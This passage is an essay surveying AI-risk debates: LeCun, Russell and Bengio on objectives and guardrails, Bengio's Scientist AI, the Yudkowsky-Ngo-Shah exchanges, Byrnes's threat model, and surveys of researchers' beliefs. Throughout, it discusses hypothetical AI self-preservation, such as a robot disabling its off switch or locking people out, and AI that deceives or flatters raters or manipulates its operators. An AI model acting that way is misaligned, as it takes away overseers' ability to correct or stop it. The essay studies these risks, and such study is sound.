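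Bengio's most technical disagreement was with LeCun. Bengio worried that an AI might become clever enough to foil attempts to set its objective. LeCun replied that equally powerful AI systems could set the objective, much as the discriminator does in a generative adversarial network, a technique both men knew well. In these networks, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio answered that learned judges like the discriminator tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing only one kind of output.

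Towards the end, LeCun said he thought everyone accepted that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to revise objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that people "somehow" couldn't modify. The planning argument is one possible explanation of that "somehow", since a far-sighted planner has a reason to stop people from changing its objective.

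Alex Turner was trying to prove the power-seeking theorem when the exchange took place. He later judged the exchange badly confused, because the participants hadn't agreed on a task environment or on what objectives the AI might have. If they had, he thought, they could have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an AI learns to do it. This explains why Russell and Zador got nowhere, since each was right about the environment he had in mind. Agreeing on these assumptions would have helped Russell and LeCun less, because Turner's theorem is about how many reward functions favour keeping options open, and LeCun's point was that designers would take care to choose others.

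### LeCun's objective-driven AI

Bengio and LeCun both spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a summary of the summit's research symposium, describes Bengio's proposal for AI that predicts the world without having goals, much as the laws of physics do, and leaves people to decide how to use the predictions. In a post reproduced on the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun rejected "the whole premise" and wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He thinks designers should give AI systems goals and build them so that they can do nothing except fulfil those goals within safety guardrails.

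LeCun (2023) sets out this design in lecture slides. It is a planner that looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, based on the states s₁ to s_T that its world model predicts:

C(s_T) + G(s₁) + … + G(s_T)

C measures how far the final state falls short of completing the task, and G measures how badly a state violates the guardrails. LeCun says the method is model predictive control, which engineers already use to run machinery. Such a controller typically carries out the first part of its plan, checks the result and plans again.

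Suppose the coffee robot works this way and has a guardrail against disabling its off switch. If the guardrail is only a penalty, it has to grow with the stakes, like the penalty for pressing the button. LeCun's post describes a stricter guardrail, a constraint that the system must obey however much coffee is at stake, so the robot leaves the button alone.

But suppose the robot can also lock the person out of the room with the switch, again in one extra step. This is worth exactly as much as pressing the button was, and it breaks no rule because the switch still works. Designers who think of this can write a broader rule against making the switch harder to reach. The dispute between LeCun and Russell is largely about whether designers will find enough of these gaps before a capable planner does.

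The guardrails also rely on the robot's world model. If the model wrongly predicts that the person has a spare key, the robot will lock the door and calculate that it is obeying even the broader rule.

### Why LeCun thinks language models are unsafe

In his post, LeCun agreed with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but he blamed their lack of objectives. He thinks they merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. In Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), a transcript from the Delhi summit, he says that people use mental models of the world to plan and to predict the consequences of their actions, and that language models don't really do this. This claim is too broad if it means that no trained network plans internally, because some do.

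LeCun had said something similar in 2019, but as a reassurance. He told Russell that AI systems of that time learned to optimize an objective in advance and then carried out their task without regard to it, so they could not depart from their original behaviour. The two statements are compatible. A system that doesn't compare outcomes won't plan to avoid being shut down, but nobody can be sure that it will follow a rule about outcomes.

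His slides also contain a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be correct only about 0.7% of the time. LeCun (2024) repeated the argument and concluded that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign. But the formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every step and that the model can never recover from one. In Delhi, LeCun acknowledged that AI systems can win mathematics olympiads, which requires long chains of correct reasoning, so their uncorrected errors must be much rarer than in this example. Moreover, the argument is about reliability, and an unreliable system can be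 dangerous even if it has no goals.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio thinks language models are unsafe because they have goals, including some that nobody chose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues attribute these goals to two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning teaches an AI to pursue goals, and imitating human text can teach it human ones, such as self-preservation. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, modelled on an idealized scientist who tries to understand the world but not to change it.

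In an overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their method starts by rewriting the training data. In an example from *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes on a talk by Bengio, the sentence "the earth is flat" becomes a statement that a certain author wrote that the earth is flat, which is true even though the original sentence is false.

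The system then has to explain why the author made the claim. It must always consider the possibility that the claim is true, but the author might also have been mistaken or joking. This trains the system to judge claims as well as attribute them. People could then ask it about the shape of the earth and get its own estimate instead of an imitation of what somebody would say.

The next step is to train a network, called the Predictor, to approximate a Bayesian posterior:

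Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

Q is the Predictor's answer, the probability that statement y is true in context x. P₀ is the prior, and D is the rewritten data. The right-hand side depends only on the prior, the data and the question, so what happens after the Predictor answers has no effect on which answer is correct.

Bengio and colleagues also require that developers never reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers, a requirement they call consequence-invariance. If developers kept whichever version made the most accurate forecasts after release, a version that forecast a bank run might cause one and then look accurate. A Predictor trained on a fixed set of past data gets no credit for causing what it forecasts. It can still predict how people will react to its forecasts, as long as nobody trains it to prefer one reaction.

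A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system answers and the probability if it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. For example, an increase in the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

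### How strong the safety argument is

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose released answers would make a serious harm too likely even with the guardrail in place:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To find R, they group possible Predictors by score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours some Predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

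They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers about safety. In his talk, Bengio compared this to playing Go at random. If each move has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of making 100 right moves in a row is 10⁻²⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world.

However, a network's mistakes don't have to be independent, because one hidden mechanism, such as a mesa-optimizer with its own goal, could coordinate them all. Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause doesn't matter, because the resulting pattern of mistakes would still be rare among Predictors that score equally well. But training might favour networks that contain such a mechanism. That would make C large, and the theorem assumes a limit on C instead of proving one. Hubinger and colleagues' question of whether training tends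 to produce hidden optimizers therefore remains open.

The theorem also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or harm from honest mistakes. It doesn't establish that the data contain enough information for even a perfect Bayesian to recognize the relevant dangers. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the data must achieve, but they don't yet have a complete algorithm for doing it.

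*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the earlier proposal, argues that it would be hard to train such a model without human text, and that using it brings back a model that can play a malicious character. Rewriting the data is meant to prevent this, but only experiments can show whether it does. A commenter in an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defends the design more modestly, arguing that training that doesn't select a system for its effects seems much less likely to produce an agent, though we don't understand enough to rule out producing one by accident.

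LeCun has a different objection to this kind of design. In a 2022 interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he criticized "religious probabilists" and said nobody knows how to make a world model completely probabilistic. The world models he proposes learn abstract representations and ignore details they can't predict. Bengio and colleagues accept that exact Bayesian calculation is usually impossible, so they rely on approximation, use wide safety margins, and have the system give no answer when the Predictor is too uncertain.

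### How far apart the designs are

Part of the disagreement about objectives is over what the word means. The Predictor has an objective in LeCun's sense, since training pushes it to match the posterior, but Bengio wants it to have no preferences about what happens in the world. Such a system can be useful in the same way as a weather forecast, because the people who use it have goals of their own.

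But companies want AI that acts, and Bengio has since moved closer to LeCun's position. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he could have explained his proposal better. An honest predictor can become an agent if people ask it how likely each action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose what to do. For the coffee robot, they might ask how likely each plan is to both deliver the coffee and leave the off switch working.

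Bengio's design resembles objective-driven AI in combining a model of the world with an explicit goal and a safeguard. It would have the same problem with the locked door if the safety goal mentioned only a working switch. A possible advantage is that people could ask the Predictor in plain language whether a plan would make the robot harder to stop. They would need to trust the answer, which is why Bengio cares so much about honesty. He says similar mathematics can give the agent the same kind of guarantee, but the theorem published in July 2026 covers only the Predictor.

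### Testing the claim on the three researchers

LeCun's recommended design is close to the system in Russell's example, with guardrails added. Yet LeCun is not among the researchers most worried about AI, so thinking of AI as a planner is not enough to make someone fear it. He and Russell hold different beliefs, none of which come from the mathematics of planning, about how well designers will choose objectives, what people could do to stop a dangerous machine, and how much time there would be to correct a mistake.

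However, LeCun made his name with neural networks for recognizing images, so planning isn't really the formalism he started from. Bengio is a better comparison because he also made his name in deep learning. Their early work gave little reason to expect that they would be on opposite sides by 2023. Bengio and Russell signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, while LeCun, in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, likens such a delay to "a new wave of obscurantism".

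Their reasons for distrusting language models fit the claim better. LeCun, who favours planners, thinks the models lack an objective. Bengio, who favours a Bayesian predictor, thinks hidden goals distort their output. Each man's current formalism is a good guide to his diagnosis and remedy, but a poor guide to how worried he is.

Even with this link, the formalism may not have come first. Bengio told Wiblin that he had been developing the ideas behind Scientist AI for almost two years, so he began after he had become worried about losing control of AI. His concern probably led him to this use of Bayesian methods, and the mathematics then seems to have changed his outlook. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported that Bengio had become more optimistic "by a big margin", and Bengio told Wiblin that this was mostly because of his recent mathematical work.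 He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than an accidental loss of control. This is some evidence that formal work can change a researcher's threat model, though anyone who invents a safety method has a reason to be hopeful about it.

Some readers of the 2019 exchange thought research style explained the disagreement better than any formalism did. LeCun prefers to experiment, fix problems as they appear and work out the theory later, while Russell wants a sound theory before anyone builds a powerful system. On this view, whether researchers worked on planning or Bayesian inference, theorists would tend to side with Russell, and those who had spent their careers getting systems to work would tend to side with LeCun.

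## Disputes among alignment researchers over ideal agents and trained networks

A preference for theory or for building things can't easily explain disagreements between people who do similar work and share a worry. In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky argued about AI risk with Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah in online chats, which his institute published almost unedited. All three knew the theory of ideal agents, and all three thought AI could cause a catastrophe. They disagreed about how much one can learn from the theory about the networks that developers will actually train.

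### Danger in the plan

Yudkowsky started from the view that one of the first few groups to have general AI must use it to stop anyone else from building a version that destroys the world. He expected those groups to have between three months and two years to act. His stock example of how to do this is a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that melts the world's AI chips. He says he doesn't plan to build it and mentions it only to show how much power the job requires.

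Ngo asked whether a safer kind of AI could help. He thought a system trained to prove theorems might become far better at it than any person without acquiring goals about the real world. People evolved in a harsh environment full of rivals, which rewarded seeking power, and a network trained on mathematics would have no such history.

Yudkowsky partly agreed about mathematics, and said he would switch to that research at once if a proof could save the world. He thought science was more dangerous, because a scientist has to choose experiments by predicting what they will reveal, which is a form of planning. He compared the problem to building an AI that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. The skill is the same, so the AI could drive blue cars without being trained on them. An AI that can steer a complicated world towards a working nanomachine may likewise be able to steer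 its operators.

Ngo then proposed a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and never tries to carry them out. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but objected that a user could describe the real world as the hypothetical situation and get a plan for it. He thought the danger lay in the work itself, not in "the way you're doing the work".

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who moderated the discussion, compared a powerful plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target, refocusing when there is fog and changing direction when there are mirrors. In this analogy, a person who shuts the AI down is another obstacle, like the fog, so people are asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except them. Similarly, an office coffee robot that can get past a locked door and a broken lift already has much of what it needs to get past a person with an off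 switch.

Even if the robot has the ability, it might not use it. Ngo suggested training a system to spend 99% of its thinking on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who carry out its plans. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system that designs nanomachines. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finished a thought about killing its operators.

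A commenter in a later discussion tested this kind of argument on different tasks. It clearly fails for winning at chess, and the commenter was willing to assume that it works for taking over the galaxy, but asked why curing cancer should be more like taking over the galaxy than like chess. The commenter thought that proving the Riemann hypothesis might be like chess, which fits Yudkowsky's own view that mathematics might be an exception.

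### Trusting an abstraction

Ngo thought Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake years earlier, when he argued with the economist Robin Hanson about AI that improves itself. Ngo said Yudkowsky's claims in both cases "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". Yudkowsky had already admitted that AI had advanced a great deal without improving itself, but he replied that Ngo's complaint was "what it could potentially feel like from the inside to not get an abstraction".

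Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to test an abstraction. In an exchange quoted in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Ngo asks for advance predictions that would distinguish a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor. He compares Yudkowsky's idea to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which he considers too vague to make reliable predictions. Yudkowsky replies that the way to test Newton's calculus is to check whether the planets behave as his particular equations require, not to ask for some valuable object it has produced. Ngo accepts this for calculus, because physicists know exactly how to apply it, but says he can't tell whether Yudkowsky's idea is that well defined.

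Yudkowsky's account of how he learned the idea bears on whether training shapes views of risk. He says that thinking about human intelligence and evolution was not enough, and that the idea became clear only when he wrote a story about a time machine that forces events into a consistent loop and kills its builders because they would otherwise have broken the loop. He attributes other people's doubts about the idea to a lack of practice, as he does with doubts about money pumps. But the practice that made the idea clear to him was writing fiction, which could also have taught him to see the pattern in systems that lack it.

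Ngo said the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate, and less because of the theory of agents. He thought "our different underlying attitudes towards high-level abstractions" had held the technical discussion back.

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo describes a continuous range between memorizing patterns and general intelligence, and says he was closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT language models appeared. He also said during the debate that he would be much less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex reinforcement learning environments before they could reason.

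### Shah's question about the goal

Shah accepted more of the argument than Ngo did. He agreed that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences, and that people will eventually build AI capable of it. He wanted to know why the AI would use that reasoning to pursue a bad goal.

They tried to settle this by discussing a specific system. Yudkowsky suggested a scaled-up version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. In his scenario, it plays every video game, reads the internet and controls robots, and eventually learns that people affect its results. It then manipulates people because they are in its way, just as it stomps on a Goomba, an enemy in *Super Mario Bros.* Shah agreed that this would be a disaster if the system had a misaligned goal, but he still wanted to know which goal it had and how training had produced it.

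Shah asked about training the AI on human judgments of what to do in situations where it is too weak to cause harm. He saw no strong reason to expect this to either work or fail in dangerous situations. Reversing the car analogy, he said that training a robot only on blue cars would not make it bad at driving red ones, and asked why good values shouldn't carry over as well as driving skill. Yudkowsky replied, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

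Soares explained the difference by arguing that almost every training task rewards effective planning, so the network constantly practices it, whereas human values are complicated and much less connected to most tasks. Shah replied that internet text contains a lot of information about human values, and that training on human feedback is fairly close to training on values.

Shah also pointed to a robot that learns what a person wants, like the one in the off-switch game, as proof that an expected-utility maximizer can try to find out what is good. Yudkowsky agreed that the mathematics permits this, but thought nobody knew how to choose the robot's starting assumptions. Early on, such a robot might pull someone back from a cliff because its best guess is that people matter. If its assumptions later lead it to value something else, it will have no reason to let anyone correct it. They still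 disagreed about the danger, though Ngo remarked that everyone agreed on the mathematical point.

Near the end of their exchange, Shah complained that the argument had become circular. Yudkowsky kept showing that a capable AI with a bad goal would make terrible plans, which Shah had never denied. In a follow-up, Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect an AI to have a bad goal. One was goal misgeneralization, which he illustrated with the example of people, who evolved to reproduce but now build Moon rockets.

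His other reason applies even if training works perfectly. People make systematic mistakes when they judge an AI's behaviour, and a network that learns exactly what earns approval will learn those mistakes too. If people rate the coffee robot higher when it flatters them, the robot that understands its ratings best will flatter them, and a more capable one might take control of the ratings. This argument is stronger than the comparison with evolution because it doesn't rely on training going wrong. But it assumes that the AI will value whatever produces the ratings, which is close to the disputed claim that reinforcement learning makes agents want reward.

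Shah suspected that the real disagreement was about evidence. He was more inclined to trust arguments about what training selects for, while Yudkowsky preferred arguments about the mechanisms a mind needs to do difficult work. Yudkowsky doubted, for example, that a text-only GPT-5 would learn to do serious science before something more like MuZero ended the world. Language models have since become much better at science than he expected. But developers now give them long reasoning steps and a lot of reinforcement learning, and he had said that even small design changes might put his prediction in doubt, so both sides can find some support in the outcome.

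### Engineering and philosophy

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, described a similar divide in a series of essays in early 2022. Researchers who take what he calls the engineering approach study problems in existing AI systems, including minor ones that seem likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced AI and use thought experiments, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Steinhardt found that each group tended to consider the other's work misguided.

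He came mostly from the engineering side but concluded that most machine learning researchers undervalue philosophy. Uranium sustains a chain reaction only when there is enough of it, and he argued that engineers who take the history of AI seriously should likewise expect larger systems to surprise them. Thought experiments can suggest where to look for those surprises. But he also argued that findings about present systems often carry over surprisingly well to future ones.

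Steinhardt's distinction concerns which evidence a researcher trusts, so people who work on planning, Bayesian inference or reinforcement learning can fall on either side of it. An engineer can run experiments on planners, and Ngo and Shah relied on thought experiments throughout their arguments with Yudkowsky. Conflicting vocabulary makes the divide worse. In the discussion of *Framing approaches to alignment and the hard problem of AI*, one commenter complains that AI safety researchers have invented terms that clash with those of deep learning.

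### Byrnes's threat model

Steve Byrnes takes thought experiments seriously and also pays close attention to how language models learn. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he calls it bizarrely over-optimistic to put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less, yet he thinks current language models are generally not scheming. He holds both views because he expects a different kind of AI to replace these models.

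He expects future AI to work more like a human brain, and classes such AI as actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. In such a system, the critic estimates how much reward a thought or plan will lead to, and the actor learns to choose those with high estimates. Nobody has built the version he has in mind, but he expects its safety problems to resemble MuZero's more than a chatbot's.

Byrnes focuses on where an AI gets its abilities. A language model first learns to predict text, and the same training makes it produce text. Training on text in which people write "a" in a certain context makes the model more likely to write "a" there itself. A person who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns where to get ice cream, but doesn't join the queue unless they want some or want to fit in. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI would learn the way this person does, so it could learn everything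 about human kindness from observation and still have no wish to be kind.

He attributes 99% of a language model's competent behaviour to imitation. In a partly invented example, an untrained network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Predicting text | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times |
| Feedback from people or other AIs | 1% | 10 times |
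| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% | 30 times |

Measured in powers of ten, text prediction supplies 47 of the total of about 49.5, or 95%. That is less than 99%, but it supports Byrnes's point that later training mostly selects among abilities the model already has. The measure understates the last stage, which contributes only 3% of the total but turns a model that almost always fails into a useful one. Byrnes says his rule may stop holding if reinforcement learning grows enough, and that people should then worry more about deception.

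Byrnes explains the worry with a sketch, which he calls oversimplified, that divides a model's behaviour into three kinds. To use my own percentages, suppose that after the model learns to predict text, 60% of its behaviour is reliably nice, 5% is nice until it gets a chance to betray people, and 35% is rude or incoherent. Human feedback removes the third kind, but raters can't tell the first two apart, so their shares rise to 92% and 8%. The model seems much nicer, although more of its behaviour is now treacherous. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks then rewards success by whatever means, which he expects to favour treachery further. He thinks a brain-like AI would be worse because it would never have imitated nice people.

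### The drive for approval

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* addresses why most people aren't ruthless if ruthless planning is the natural result of reinforcement learning. Byrnes attributes this to a part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward. It makes us feel good when someone who is paying attention to us feels good. It also works when we only imagine what a friend or hero would think, so we can take pride in following a rule that nobody sees us follow. Byrnes thinks other explanations, including shard theory and the idea that people just aren't clever enough, are wrong or too vague.

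An engineer couldn't produce the same effect by pressing a reward button whenever the coffee robot left its off switch alone. Byrnes predicts that the robot would learn to want people to see it leave the switch alone, and would disable the switch once nobody was looking. Approval Reward works differently because it responds to a person's thoughts as well as their actions.

This affects which desires an agent wants to have. An ordinary planner protects its goals from change, for the reason Omohundro gave. People often want their desires to change, for instance when they wish they enjoyed homework rather than sweets. Byrnes thinks this is mostly because we approve of desires that would impress the people we admire.

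He even uses Approval Reward to explain long-term planning. An eighteen-year-old who hopes to become a doctor has never experienced the reward of being one, but feels proud of signing up for a chemistry class today. We are suspicious of people who plan without this immediate pride. When someone takes a highly paid job to give the money away, for example, many people assume they really want the salary.

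Byrnes argues that pessimists are thinking of agents without such a drive, while optimists are thinking of agents that have one. People with the drive find it natural for a helper to accept correction, but theorists of rational agents find this strange. He says a utility-maximizer model can't represent the drive at all under common assumptions. Shah's trick of scoring whole histories could technically capture it, so the claim is more plausible for the simple utility functions theorists usually write down.

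### Replies to Byrnes

One objection is that this misstates Yudkowsky's view by having him assume that training would produce an agent with one tidy utility function. In 2021, he instead described networks that might learn dozens of small desires related to prediction, which could later combine into a goal nobody intended. He would presumably have the same worry about a learned desire for approval, so giving an AI something like Approval Reward would answer Byrnes's central concern but not necessarily Yudkowsky's. Byrnes says he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because they disagree about how precisely an AI's values have to match ours.

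In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, criticizes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that an AI could have strange motives and still be safe, provided that it doesn't try to seize power in the situations it actually meets. For example, a coffee robot might have an unexplained love of blue mugs and still never touch its off switch. Pessimists can answer that a much more capable robot will meet situations in which its love of blue mugs matters a great deal.

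A drive for approval might not be enough for safety either. Byrnes acknowledges that it also leads people to seek status and avoid blame, and an AI that cared about its reputation with the wrong people could proudly do terrible things. He doesn't know how to write a suitable reward function, so his proposal is still a research problem.

The most important reply for present systems is that language models may become general AI without the change Byrnes forecasts. They already show some behaviour that resembles a drive for approval. Pessimists call it fake or brittle, which confuses optimists. Asked who is right, Byrnes answers "Beats me", because he doesn't expect language models to become general AI. People should weigh the evidence evenly, so anyone who grew more worried when Microsoft's early Bing chatbot threatened its users should be somewhat reassured when later chatbots don't.

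### Formalism or forecast?

If these researchers disagree mainly about which kind of AI people will build, Byrnes has to concede that his argument gives much less reason to worry about a general AI that gets most of its abilities from imitation. He nearly concedes this already. Optimists have to concede that we can learn little from a well-behaved chatbot about an agent that learned without human text. Conceding would be harder for Yudkowsky, who would have to accept that an AI could do work important enough to save or destroy the world without the kind of planning he fears.

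If Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree mainly about formalism, Yudkowsky would have to concede that applying a theory of perfect optimizers to a trained network requires separate evidence. Ngo would have to accept that the difficulty of a task can reveal something about how any system must solve it, including systems nobody has built. Shah had largely accepted this kind of reasoning about an AI's abilities, but not about its goals.

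The forecast seems to explain most of the gap between Byrnes and researchers who are optimistic about language models. It explains less of the gap between Shah and Yudkowsky, who still disagreed after agreeing to discuss a scaled-up MuZero. Their remaining disagreement was about whether good goals learned in training carry over to new situations as well as abilities do, not about the mathematics of expected utility.

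Yudkowsky suggested an experiment on this, which he hoped Redwood Research, an AI safety group, could run. Redwood would train a model to recognize nonviolent text from GPT-3, then change the text enough to reveal what the model had learned instead of nonviolence. Shah also expected GPT-3 to fail, because he thought it didn't understand the relevant ideas well enough, so a failure would have fitted both their views. He thought a more capable AI might pass.

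## What interviews and surveys show about field and belief

Testing whether ordinary AI researchers' views of risk vary with their field requires putting the same arguments to many of them. Vael Gates came closest to doing this in February and March 2022, interviewing 97 machine learning researchers. Gates chose 92 from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The interviewees' median age was about 30 and 38 were PhD students, so many had only recently learned the mathematics they used.

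### Two arguments put to 97 researchers

Gates asked interviewees to imagine an AI running a company. The alignment argument was that a very intelligent system is dangerous because it won't optimize exactly what its designers intended. The instrumental argument was that such a system will have a reason to stop people from switching it off or getting in its way, as the coffee robot does when it presses the button.

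Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 40 never called it valid. For the instrumental argument, the figure was 36 of 91. At least 18 researchers called the alignment argument valid at one point and invalid at another, and Gates's team counted all of them as accepting it.

In the table below, rejecting an argument means never calling it valid. The last column is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that would be compatible with the answers if the interviewees were a random sample of their field.

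| Field | Rejected the alignment argument | Rejected the instrumental argument | Answers on the instrumental argument | Range compatible with those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 12% | 22% | 9 | 3–60% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 32% | 25 | 15–54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% | 19 | 20–67% |
| Language processing | 58% | 45% | 11 | 17–77% |
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% | 19 | 24–71% |
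| Robotics | 38% | 50% | 8 | 16–84% |

The differences between fields could be due to chance. Two of the nine inference researchers (22%) rejected the instrumental argument, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 60%. The ranges for all six fields include 40%, the rate for the whole sample. Among vision researchers, 47% rejected the argument. If the true rates for inference and vision researchers were the same, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in four.

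The gap between those two fields on the alignment argument is harder to dismiss, since chance would produce one that large only about 4% of the time. But Gates's team used 12 field labels, or 66 possible pairs, so a few gaps of this size would be unsurprising. When the team correlated each label with accepting each argument, only work on near-term safety, which covers subjects such as privacy, fairness and robustness, passed the usual 5% threshold. That label describes a research topic, and people who work on it use many kinds of mathematics.

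### What the field labels leave out

The interviews can't test the most interesting prediction, that people who train model-free learners worry less about off switches than people who build planners, because both would count as reinforcement learning researchers and there was no label for planning. Robotics may come closest, since many robots plan their movements. Half of the eight roboticists rejected the instrumental argument, the highest share of any field. We would expect the opposite if building planners made it seem obvious that a planner would go out of its way to disable its off switch. But eight people is a small sample, and some of them may have worked on grippers or cameras instead of planning.

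The "inference" label has a similar problem. It came from researchers' websites and Google Scholar profiles, and Gates's team didn't define it. It could include Bayesian statistics, methods for finding causes in data, or both, so it's at best a rough stand-in for training in Bayesian decision theory. Researchers could also have several labels, so the same person might count under both inference and deep learning.

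The results also depend on who labelled the researchers' fields. When the team used the researchers' own descriptions of their work, 55% of the deep learning group rejected the alignment argument, compared with 35% when the labels came from profiles and websites. The figures for reinforcement learning barely changed. The team preferred the labels from profiles and websites, partly because fields that accepted one argument then tended to accept the other. This reason is slightly circular if the question is whether fields have characteristic views, because it favours labels that make them appear to.

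One person sorted most of the answers and could see each researcher's other answers while doing so. Gates corrected some of the sorting but didn't check all of it. Gates also added questions as the study went on and skipped some when a researcher seemed uninterested. This didn't necessarily favour any field, but with groups of eight or nine, two or three doubtful decisions could change the order of the fields in the table.

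The interviews don't support the suggestion that theorists tend to side with Stuart Russell and practical researchers with Yann LeCun, though the numbers are again small. Of the 16 researchers in mathematics or theory, 56% rejected the alignment argument, compared with 42% of the whole sample.

### Why the fields might differ

Even if the differences in the table are real, they could have causes other than training. Inference researchers were much more likely than others to have heard of AI alignment, with a correlation of 0.38, and reinforcement learning researchers were also more likely. Vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety. People who knew these terms were more likely to accept the instrumental argument. So inference researchers may have accepted it because they had met people who worry about AI, rather than because of the mathematics they used.

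Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment, so belonging to a community that uses the term can't explain why those 30 accepted it.

Forecasts are another possible cause. Vision researchers were less likely than others to think that advanced AI would ever arrive, and people who thought it wouldn't arrive were less likely to accept either argument. Someone who can't see how today's methods could produce a machine that runs a company may not take such a machine's incentives seriously. The strongest predictor of accepting both arguments was the ranking of the researcher's university, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 academics, a result that can't be predicted from any account of formalisms. The team calculated hundreds of correlations, though, and some will be due to chance.

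The wording of the instrumental argument matters as well. Gates's example describes a planner, an AI that notices its plans are failing because people keep shutting it down and decides to prevent this. A researcher who rejects the argument might think that a planner would accept shutdown, or that nobody will build one. The two most common objections were that designers wouldn't write such a loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) and that people or other AI systems would keep watch. LeCun gave much the same replies to Russell in 2019. These objections concern what engineers will do, and a person trained in any of the three formalisms could make them.

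About five months later, Gates's team emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. People may exaggerate such effects to be polite. But if half of them really changed their minds somewhat after one conversation, years in a field had not fixed their views very firmly.

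### Tools and agents

Field used 42 of these interviews to write his 2025 survey. He had the language model Claude extract the researchers' main objections, turned them into nine statements, and asked people to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn a bad AI off. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. He calls these two sets of beliefs the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" perspectives, and compares them with Jacob Steinhardt's engineering and philosophy approaches.

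These are correlations between answers, and Field didn't sort the respondents into two camps. Many probably hold some beliefs from each. He does compare their professions:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
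| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The professions differ greatly on whether the risks are overstated but very little on whether AIs will want to preserve themselves. If that is right, safety researchers and everyone else disagree mainly about whether people could cope with an AI that has such drives. Theories of agents deal more with the drives than with people's ability to cope with them.

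The safety researchers' averages come from very few people. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of his sample, which would be about ten out of 111. But every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, so it looks as if only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey. The academics could have included any mix of planners, Bayesians and specialists in model-free learning.

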